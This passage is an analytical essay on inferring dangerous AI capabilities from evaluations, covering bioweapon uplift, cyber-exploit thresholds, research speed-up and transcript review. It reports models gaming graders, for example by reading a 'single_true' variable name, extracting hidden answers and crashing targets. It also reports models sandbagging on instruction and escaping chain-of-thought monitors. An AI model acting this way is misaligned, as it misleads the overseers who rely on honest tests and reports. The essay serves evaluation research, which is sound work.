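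The assumption is plausible but has two gaps. First, the actor at the Critical level is an expert, who might get predictions from specialized biological software and use Astra for other parts of the work, in which case Astra's own weakness at prediction would matter less. Second, OpenAI's definition also counts a model as Critical if it can make a biological threat, even a known one, from start to finish without a human. A model could do this without being able to design a new threat, and none of the four tests measures whether Astra could run the laboratory work by itself. OpenAI may fill this gap later, since it lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it wants to monitor.

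### Whether tacit knowledge is the bottleneck

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey make the strongest case against the hypothesis. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. If that assumption is wrong, a model might be dangerous even if it can't pass on a trained scientist's experience.

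Brent and McKelvey's first piece of evidence is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training but did difficult chemical work using information from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, they think this work was considerably more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. Breivik's notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems, so he needed more than a set of instructions, and he learned the rest by persisting, without an apprenticeship.

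Brent and McKelvey also talked with three 2024 models: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus, a test case they think applies to other viruses. From these cases and earlier attempts to document laboratory procedures, they drew up a list of "elements of success", the things a technical project needs that a model can put into words. They want benchmarks that test whether models can guide people through each element, and complain that existing benchmarks overlook help to both skilled people and non-experts.

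The Breivik example is weaker evidence than it looks. He is one person who succeeded, and we don't know how many people with similar plans gave up or failed. His work was chemical, so the comparison with biology depends on a judgement about which is harder. He also succeeded without an AI model, and the easier it was for him to learn from the internet, the less a model could add. The example therefore counts against a tacit-knowledge barrier, but it doesn't show that AI provides much uplift.

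The conversations are better evidence of what the models can do, but not of what novices could do with them. Brent and McKelvey judged the guidance themselves, and no one with little training tried to follow it in a laboratory. A novice might not have known what to ask or noticed when an answer was incomplete.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes nearly the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge*. She argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and a trained eye, nose or touch. A model could have read everything published about such a procedure and still be unable to teach the physical skill. If she is right, Astra could have passed all four of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests and still been of little use to a novice who lacked that skill.

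Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "tacit". Brent and McKelvey use it for knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once someone expresses it. By that definition, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge is almost a contradiction, because one of the options has to express the answer. In OpenAI's test, the word means knowledge that scientists get from colleagues or from trying a procedure, and that people outside the field are unlikely to have. Most of it is unpublished, but an experienced scientist could explain it in a sentence or two.

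A model can supply knowledge that is merely unpublished if it has worked it out or picked it up somewhere, and OpenAI's tests are a reasonable way to find out whether it does. The tests can't show whether a novice would master the movements Olvera has in mind. Someone who thinks those movements are the bottleneck should therefore be much less worried by Astra's scores than someone who thinks the bottleneck is knowing why an experiment failed.

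Laboratory evidence doesn't fully support either side. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices were better than expected at growing cells, which takes some manual skill, but very few completed the whole sequence, and the models often gave them bad advice. The novices' success at growing cells suggests that manual skill may be a lower barrier than Olvera suggests. The low completion rate and bad advice make it harder to accept that 2024 models could already guide a typical novice through the whole sequence.

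Other researchers doubt that either kind of knowledge is the main obstacle. Sara Hooker and her co-authors argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that access to information is only one part of a chain, and that no harm can occur until someone makes a biological agent and releases it. They wanted a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test it, and found that existing research fell short. They concluded that the LLMs of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk. Their point about the rest of the chain also applies to newer models, because better answers don't by themselves provide materials or a laboratory.

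*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, answers the objection that materials and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make them easier to obtain, that some knowledge helps people get past obstacles to obtaining them, and that a person who knows about more dangerous threats can do more damage if he succeeds, even if the other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but the first is a prediction, so a company that accepts it should check from time to time whether materials and equipment have become easier to obtain.

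By 2026 the view that models can replace some tacit knowledge had become fairly common. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, describes lowering the tacit knowledge barrier as the most immediate risk of misuse. This agreement is useful for deciding which tests to run, but it isn't an independent measurement of where novices fail.

### Working attacks in cybersecurity

OpenAI had much less to infer when it assessed Astra's ability to attack software. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company tightened security and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new standards. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

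One way to meet it is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI tested almost exactly this by having its experts set Astra to work on a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, both "hardened", meaning their makers had added protections against attack. The experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

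Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found a flaw and used it to gain more control than an ordinary user should have, all in less than 12 hours.

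This shows that Astra can break into those two products under those conditions, and reaching that conclusion requires no theory of how Astra thinks. The second browser test was particularly valuable because Astra succeeded against the official release. With only the first success, OpenAI would have had to argue that the missing protections made no difference.

Some inference is still needed because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the experts tested two. Benchmarks provided further evidence. One was made from recently disclosed flaws after OpenAI became concerned that Astra might have seen older flaws in training. The security company Irregular also ran tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

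But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult category. These results are the best reason to doubt that the model meets the threshold. However, the companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and their test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra access to the web and up to 64 additional agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successful attacks, because a genuine success shows what a model can do, while a failure may only reflect the set-up. But those successes don't establish how many other hardened systems Astra could break into.

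The argument is also short because OpenAI's threshold covers developing attacks but not the damage people could do with them. To judge that damage, OpenAI describes scenarios such as the disruption of critical infrastructure or a break-in at international financial systems with losses in the billions, and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort they require. If OpenAI had defined the threshold by such damage, its experts would have needed further assumptions about attackers, defenders and the systems that depend on the software.

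### Measuring a speed-up in AI research

With a threshold for AI research, the difficulty is different. The outcome can be safe to observe, since a company can watch how fast its own models improve. But Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, applies only if AI caused the increase, which is much harder to observe than the increase itself.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". It also judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and was comparable in AI research ability to an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

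Replacing researchers is different from accelerating research. A model that could do everything a researcher does would probably speed up progress a lot, because a company could run many copies of it. But a model might also double the speed of progress by making every researcher much more productive, even if it couldn't replace any of them. The finding about replacement therefore supports the finding about speed, but Anthropic still has to estimate the speed-up.

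To see why this is hard, suppose a company's index of progress used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 22. The rate has more than doubled, but the company bought many more chips over the same period. If the chips alone would have raised the rate by 40 per cent, to 14 points, then AI accounts for a factor of 22 ÷ 14, or about 1.6. If they would have raised it by 80 per cent, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. AI has doubled the rate only if the chips alone would have raised it by no more than 10 per cent.

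There is no record of what the chips would have achieved on their own, because the company never ran its research without AI. Extra chips are also more useful if AI agents can design and run enough experiments to use them, and the agents are more useful if they have chips to run experiments on. If neither would have achieved much without the other, there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

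To help with part of the problem, the company could ask some teams, chosen at random, to work without AI for a few months and compare their progress with that of the others. But teams without AI would still benefit from software and ideas that other teams had produced with it, so the difference would tend to understate AI's effect. And even if AI made individual teams faster, the whole company might not progress faster if all the teams were waiting for the same chips.

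Bottlenecks also make it harder to infer a model's effect on research from its coding test results. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 per cent of the time needed for a research project and that a model makes coding ten times as fast. The project then takes 70 + 3 = 73 per cent as long as before, so it is about 1.4 times as fast overall. Even a model that wrote code instantly couldn't double the speed of the project. A model can therefore do spectacularly well on a coding test but have only a modest effect on research, and estimating that effect requires knowing what else researchers spend their time on.

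OpenAI mostly avoids the question of attribution by testing the model directly on research tasks. One test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78 per cent of them, below OpenAI's indicative mark for the High level. The company chose debugging because faults waste computing power and time, and because finding them requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. It expects models to improve at debugging before other research skills.

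When a model fixes a fault by itself, OpenAI doesn't have to work out whether the chips were responsible. But it then needs a theory of how much faster research would go if models could fix most faults. Anthropic can avoid this by looking at the overall rate of progress. OpenAI recognizes a similar limit in a test where the model improves the training of a small language model, since good results there don't show that it could plan and run the training of a leading one.

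Tracking both test scores and overall progress would be better than relying on either alone. If models became much better at research tasks while overall progress barely changed, the company might be testing the wrong skills. It would have reason to look for another cause if progress accelerated and the test scores did not.

### From test scores to estimates of risk

Developers usually rely on expert judgement to infer potential harm from a test score. OpenAI asked experts to help set threshold scores for its design tests. Shah and colleagues describe a similar procedure at Google DeepMind, which defines a level of capability at which misuse could occur and maps it to a score on its tests. They acknowledge that testers can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk.

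A mark shows only whether a model has reached it. Researchers can also ask experts how likely a catastrophe would be if models reached a certain level. According to the machine-written summary of Longterm Wiki's online reference page *Bioweapons*, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent without certain AI capabilities and 1.5 per cent with them. If those probabilities stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic in that time would be about 3 per cent without the capabilities and about 14 per cent with them.

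A risk estimate like this is more useful for a decision than "above the 80th percentile of virologists", because a company or government can compare it with other risks and with the cost of safeguards. But such catastrophes are rare, so the estimate is hard to check against past cases.

Asking experts does not remove the need for a bottleneck hypothesis either. In the invented four-step project, suppose three experts see the same test score and think the model would raise the novice's chance at the third step to 15, 30 and 60 per cent. Their estimates for the whole project are then 5.4, 10.8 and 21.6 per cent, a fourfold range that comes entirely from their views on one step. An average would hide the disagreement. Asking each expert to estimate every step separately would show where they disagree and which experiment might settle it.

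Ho and Berg conclude that public benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models, with uncertain implications for the risk of biological weapons, and that existing tests don't fully resolve the strongest sceptics' objections. Harder questions would solve the first problem but do little about the second, because a sceptic who thinks novices fail for lack of materials or manual skill has no reason to change his mind when a model answers them.

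Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. They say companies that can't justify the assumptions should still run the tests, but should not use the results to argue that a model is safe. They would also have regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. They think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so this severe rule could stop most work on advanced models.

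The requirement to publish assumptions is easier to defend. OpenAI already states its hypothesis about tacit knowledge but supports it largely with expert opinion. It could support the hypothesis better by comparing test scores with the results of uplift trials. If laboratory troubleshooting is the bottleneck, novices should do better with models that score higher on the troubleshooting tests, and most of the improvement should come at the steps where people used to get stuck. If scores rise with each generation of models but novices keep failing at the same steps, OpenAI will need a different proxy.

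## What the route reveals about a passed or failed test

Comparing test scores with uplift trials takes months, but testers can begin checking a score much sooner by reading the transcripts. They can't tell from the score alone why a model passed or failed. A model may pass because it has the ability the test was built to measure, or because it found a shortcut that earns credit without that ability. It may fail because it lacks the ability, or for another reason, such as refusing to answer.

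| Result | Reason | Signs in the transcript | What follows for the present model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Relevant ability | The model works its way from the material provided to the answer | It can do the task under the tested conditions |
| Pass | Shortcut | The model finds the answer ready-made, or satisfies the marking software in some other way | The pass counts only if the shortcut would also work outside the test |
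| Fail | Lack of ability | The model understands the task, has working tools and enough time, and still goes wrong | It probably can't do the task with this set-up |
| Fail | Another reason | The model refuses, stops early or has faulty tools, or the marking is wrong | Very little, in either direction |

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues did this kind of sorting in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), when they revised CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). The agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, and must get the code running and report a figure from the results. The hardest version had 45 tasks, and the best agents were scoring close to 100 per cent. The team used language models to search the agents' logs for signs of problems, then inspected every failed task and everything the models had flagged by hand.

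The team found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20, an agent could get the answer with almost no work from a file that already existed. Four tasks had both problems. The team removed 16 of the 31 flawed tasks and corrected the other 15. These flaws had been hard to see when agents were weaker, because the agents often got stuck installing software before they could use a shortcut.

After the team dealt with the shortcuts and added ten new tasks, the best agent still scored 100 per cent and the next four scored 97.4 per cent. The high scores had not depended on the shortcuts, but nobody could have known that without reading the logs.

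### Passing by the relevant ability

Test designers can make a genuine pass easier to recognize by building some of the checks into the test. ExploitGym, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks OpenAI used for Astra, contains 869 known software flaws. A model gets no credit for partial progress. To pass, it has to break into a restricted computer and retrieve a code, which it can't have memorized because the computer generates it during the test. A second model then has to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

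Material that has never been public also helps. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what programs do without seeing their source code. It uses 19 privately developed programs. With up to four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent. Neither model is likely to have seen the answers before, so these scores are good evidence of skill.

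An agent can pass a test by a route the designers didn't intend. Some agents on CORE-Bench ran only the part of a paper's code that produced the required figure, or wrote short programs to get it. Nadgir and colleagues kept these as passes because the agents had computed the figure correctly. That is right if a pass is meant to show that an agent can obtain a particular result, but too generous if it is meant to show that the agent can reproduce an entire paper.

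Even a genuine pass counts towards a capability threshold only as far as the test resembles what the threshold describes. ExploitGym tests attacks on known flaws, while OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires attacks that use unknown flaws or novel strategies. A perfect score on ExploitGym therefore wouldn't show that a model had reached the Critical level.

### Passing by a shortcut

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of shortcut. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic marking. CAISI found both when it searched its old transcripts.

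Some models looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. Others downloaded a newer version of a program with the fault already fixed, or switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass. By a lower-bound estimate, each of these tricks produced a passing answer in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the logs for its benchmark. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8 per cent of the logs showed models passing by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use.

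Crashing a server doesn't show that a model can exploit a particular flaw. But an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers only has to crash them, so for that threat the same result counts as a success. Messick's point about reading skill suggests a workable rule: a shortcut counts towards a threshold if someone trying to cause the harm could also use it.

#### A clue in a variable's name

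A protein test that OpenAI used for Astra, and has since retired, contained a shortcut that plainly fails this rule. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one did, but the testers deliberately didn't tell the model how many to look for. Some checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test's software that included "single_true".

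If a model has to name exactly the right set of proteins, there are 31 possible sets, so a random guess has about a 3 per cent chance of being right. If the model knows that the right set contains only one protein, its guess has a 20 per cent chance. OpenAI's danger threshold was 30 per cent, so this clue alone could take a model with no knowledge of proteins two-thirds of the way there.

Nobody designing a real protein will find such a clue, so points earned this way don't measure danger. The shortcut didn't affect OpenAI's verdict on Astra, since only interim checkpoints used it and the final model scored 0.0 per cent. But OpenAI learned of the problem by analysing transcripts, and if the scores had been higher, it could easily have mistaken them for progress in biology.

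#### Remembering a different flaw

The shortcut on ExploitBench is harder to judge. This benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty code, a short description and the repair, and has five attempts to build an attack. ExploitBench uses milestone scoring, with 16 steps that lead up to running any code the attacker chooses. The model receives full credit if any attempt reaches that final goal, and otherwise receives credit for the share of steps it has shown.

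Astra scored 100 per cent, but under these rules a model can get a perfect score even if four out of five of its attempts fail. It also doesn't have to use the flaw it is given. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the given flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to take control. OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the score.

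Astra's success in that task doesn't count towards the Critical level, because the flaw it used was already public. It does count if the threat is criminals attacking companies that still run software with that flaw because they are slow to update. For that threat, a model that can find another way in after the first one fails is arguably more worrying than one that does only what the test requires.

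For its newer benchmark, OpenAI used 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. This result is better evidence of skill, since Astra can't have seen these flaws in training. It may have seen similar ones, though. Using recent flaws also doesn't help if a model can look up the answers during the test.

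Astra departed from the intended route on the new set as well, discovering two previously unknown flaws and using them in its attacks. An ExploitGym judge might have rejected such an attack for relying on an unrelated bug. But OpenAI's Critical threshold describes finding unknown flaws, so these discoveries are stronger evidence that Astra meets it than the intended solutions would have been.

### One model with three time horizons

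Testers who want a single figure for a model have to decide how to treat the runs in which it cheated, and this decision can matter more than anything else about the result. METR (2026) had to make this decision in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how often the model completes each task and calculates the length at which the success rate would be 50 per cent.

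METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
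| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the test's reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is below eight hours in the first case and above eight hours in the other two. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks the model attempted.

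How to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim is that the model has shown it can do the tasks legitimately, cheating should count as failure, though the score may then understate the model's ability because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the same loopholes exist in the situation the claim is about. They don't if the claim is that a model can do AI research by itself, because an unsolved research problem has no hidden file containing the answer.

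Leaving out runs in which the model cheated is fair only if it is as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the tester discards runs that would probably have failed, which makes the model look more capable than it is. In METR's case, leaving these runs out also meant there was no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

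A cybersecurity tester might be interested in the cheating itself. Getting protected code out of a test environment is a small break-in, so a run that counts as a failed programming test may be evidence that the model can attack software.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

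Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be a better solution. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Failing for lack of ability

A failed test is good evidence of inability only when the tester has ruled out other explanations. The transcript should show that the model understood the task, had working tools and enough time, and made a serious attempt. The evidence is stronger if the model fails the same way on repeated runs.

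Astra might have scored low on the biological design tests for the Critical level because its safety training made it hold back. To check, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse. This version scored slightly lower than ordinary Astra on the test about changes to a human protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly higher on the cell-entry test (0.45 against 0.42), so refusals can't explain much of the shortfall.

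A model might still fail a test because of poor elicitation, even if it has the capability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as lower bounds, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more ability. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities agreed at a conference of AI scientists, says that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that would give dangerous instructions if people asked in an unusual format, a flaw discovered only after the model's release.

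When a model fails a test, the tester can usually claim only that it fails with the set-up used in the test. That may be enough if an attacker would have no better set-up.

Sorting failures by cause shows that few clearly reflect a lack of ability. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on the revised CORE-Bench. In 18, the agent calculated the wrong thing, and in 14 it ran out of time trying one repair after another. Six came from slow processes, rounding or answer format, which have little to do with skill. Even the wrong calculations are ambiguous, because 14 of the 18 came from agents using the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, which may have contributed to the errors.

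### Failing for another reason

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. One CORE-Bench question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest, so an agent that read the graph correctly would be marked wrong. Four tasks were impossible, for example because the data were no longer online. Testers can usually correct such mistakes once they find them, but it is harder to work out what a model could have done with better tools, or if it had not refused to answer.

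#### Weak elicitation

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.3 per cent of the revised CORE-Bench tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 94.9 per cent with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, at the same reasoning setting. Extra time doesn't explain the higher score, because Codex CLI had only 45 minutes for each task and CORE-Agent had five hours.

GPT-5.4 failed one task when using CORE-Agent. It found that the links to its data led to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. When it used Codex CLI for the same task, it ran the code, worked out why it crashed, changed one setting and finished. A tester who saw only the failed run might have concluded that the model couldn't debug research code.

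GPT-5.4 solved all 39 tasks with at least one of the scaffolds, so its 19 failures with CORE-Agent don't show that any task was beyond its ability. Counting only the best run for each task can overstate a model's ability, since some of those runs may have succeeded by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all the tasks with CORE-Agent, but only 92.3 per cent with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have thought Opus 4.6 nearly twice as good as GPT-5.4, but the two models scored almost equally when each used its own company's scaffold. A software update can also change the score. GPT-5.1 scored about 40 per cent higher with an older version of Codex CLI than with a newer one, which ran fewer commands and generated a quarter as much text.

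The score that matters for a capability threshold is the best one an attacker could plausibly obtain. If a model fails a test with one scaffold, the developer should at least try another before treating the failure as reassuring.

#### Refusals

Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge from 63.33 to 90.00 per cent, past the 80 per cent mark. The test has 60 questions, so the number counted as correct rose from 38 to 54. Whether Astra passes the mark therefore depends on how to score 16 questions that it refused to answer, or did not answer fully, for safety reasons.

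The adjusted score counts every question Astra declined as correct, so it is an upper bound on what Astra would have scored by answering everything. Astra needed ten of those 16 to reach the pass mark. If it had guessed among the four options, it would have got about four right, for a total score of 70 per cent. If it had got 86 per cent of them right, as it did on the 44 it answered, it would have got about 14 and passed.

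Astra probably knew most of these answers rather than guessing, but the questions it declined may also have been harder than the rest.

Using the upper bound is sensible when missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. But it is a poor way to compare models, because refusing more often is enough to raise a model's adjusted score. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

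How refusals are scored doesn't change the verdict on the virology troubleshooting test. Astra scored far above the threshold whether OpenAI counted refusals as wrong or right, and it scored 57.8 per cent in a separate run by SecureBio, which excluded them.

OpenAI could replace the upper bound with a direct measurement by giving the tacit-knowledge questions to a helpful-only version of the model, as it did with the design tests.

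#### Sandbagging

A model that gets a question wrong on purpose, which is called sandbagging, may give the same answer as one that doesn't know. To see how well models can do this, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. If the threshold for danger had been 75 per cent, sandbagging would have brought the score below it. The lower score wouldn't look suspicious by itself, because a multiple-choice score is evidence of sandbagging only if it is worse than guessing.

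The experiment shows that models can sandbag when told to, but not that they do so unprompted. A January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. Still, a developer that relies on a low score needs some evidence that the model was trying. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers before retesting it may help here too.

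### The limits of reading transcripts

Reading transcripts takes a long time. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of them, and the institute's transcripts are often dozens of pages long. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 1,065 hours to read them all, or roughly half a year of full-time work.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the reviewers receive a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. They can also use an "other" category and flag unintended solutions.

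People still need to check the results of automated review, particularly when cheating is rare. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and that a reviewing model catches 27 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 127 transcripts, and nearly four out of five of those flags would be false alarms, so a tester who deducted marks without checking them would mostly be marking down runs that involved no cheating.

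Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. Hamin and Edelman define it by its effect on the measurement, while AISI defines it as taking an action that is out of scope. A model that reads an answer from a file nobody told it to avoid may have broken no rule but has still spoiled the measurement. These differences make published cheating rates hard to compare. AISI found that all five models in a study of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. CAISI's much lower rates come from different benchmarks and include only cheating that produced a passing answer.

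Reviewers can also miss problems they aren't looking for or that show up only in some runs. When Nadgir and colleagues first ran the code for one CORE-Bench task, it gave the same answer three times. Later, several agents got the task wrong even though their transcripts contained no apparent mistakes. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. They plan to keep updating the benchmark as they find more problems.

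The most serious limitation is that a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) may not reveal how it reached its answer. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. In its sandbagging experiment, OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's sandbagging on the WMDP questions, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

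A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. AISI tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics without written reasoning, and estimated its time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate the estimate. But if the increase is even partly real, finding nothing suspicious in the written reasoning is weaker evidence for Astra than it was for earlier models.

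A model's actions are harder to disguise than its reasons. A complete log shows that a model opened a file, whatever reason the model gave for opening it. Such logs help with coding and cybersecurity tests, but much less with multiple-choice questions, where the only action may be choosing an answer.

Testers can also check the route by changing the test. In SEC-bench Pro, models must find flaws in browser software and demonstrate them. OpenAI had another AI agent check, for each solution, whether repairing the intended flaw would stop the demonstration from working. If the demonstration still works after the repair, the model must have found a different flaw, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

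## How outcome scores can miss coming capabilities

Suppose two models each make ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Model A always stops at step 3 because it can't work out how the network is laid out. Model B always completes 31 steps and stops only because the testers didn't install a program it needs. Both score 0 out of 10 because neither ever finishes, but installing that program might raise Model B's score to 10. If attackers could install it themselves, Model B is already dangerous, and it scored 0 because of weak elicitation. If they couldn't, the company should still expect any successor that can write the program itself to be dangerous.

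Model A's prospects are harder to judge because nobody has tested it on the later steps. It may be bad at all of them, or it may lack only a skill needed for step 3. Testers could find out by completing step 3 for it and letting it continue from there.

### Small improvements over 32 steps

If a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any failed step ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is:

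**P(finish) = p³²**

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed | Chance of no finishes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 | Less than 0.1% |

The failure rate per step roughly halves from each row to the next, so these models improve at a fairly steady pace. But a tester who counts only finished attacks would see almost no change between the first two rows, then an apparent sudden leap. A tester who tracks the average number of steps completed would notice the improvement much earlier, because that average more than doubles while the outcome score is still close to zero.

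Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length of task, H, that a model completes half the time:

**H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p**

A model that gets 98 per cent of steps right has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 34 steps without an error, while one that gets 99 per cent right has about the same chance of completing 69. On a test of single steps, the second model would score only one percentage point higher. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

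### Retries, recovery and linked failures

The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. If it instead notices each failed step and gets one more try, with the same 90 per cent chance of success, its chance of completing a step rises to 99 per cent. Its chance of finishing the attack rises from 3 to 72 per cent. Learning to notice mistakes can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the number of mistakes. But a second try won't help a model that fails because it lacks a tool or a piece of knowledge.

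Failures may also cluster. Suppose a model gets every step right in nine attempts out of ten and every step wrong in the tenth. It completes each step 90 per cent of the time and also finishes 90 per cent of its attempts, whereas it would finish only 3 per cent if the failures were independent.

Whole attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 software tasks, many of which each model attempted several times. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. A model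 that has failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another attempt than its average success rate suggests.

A model's chance of completing a step can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

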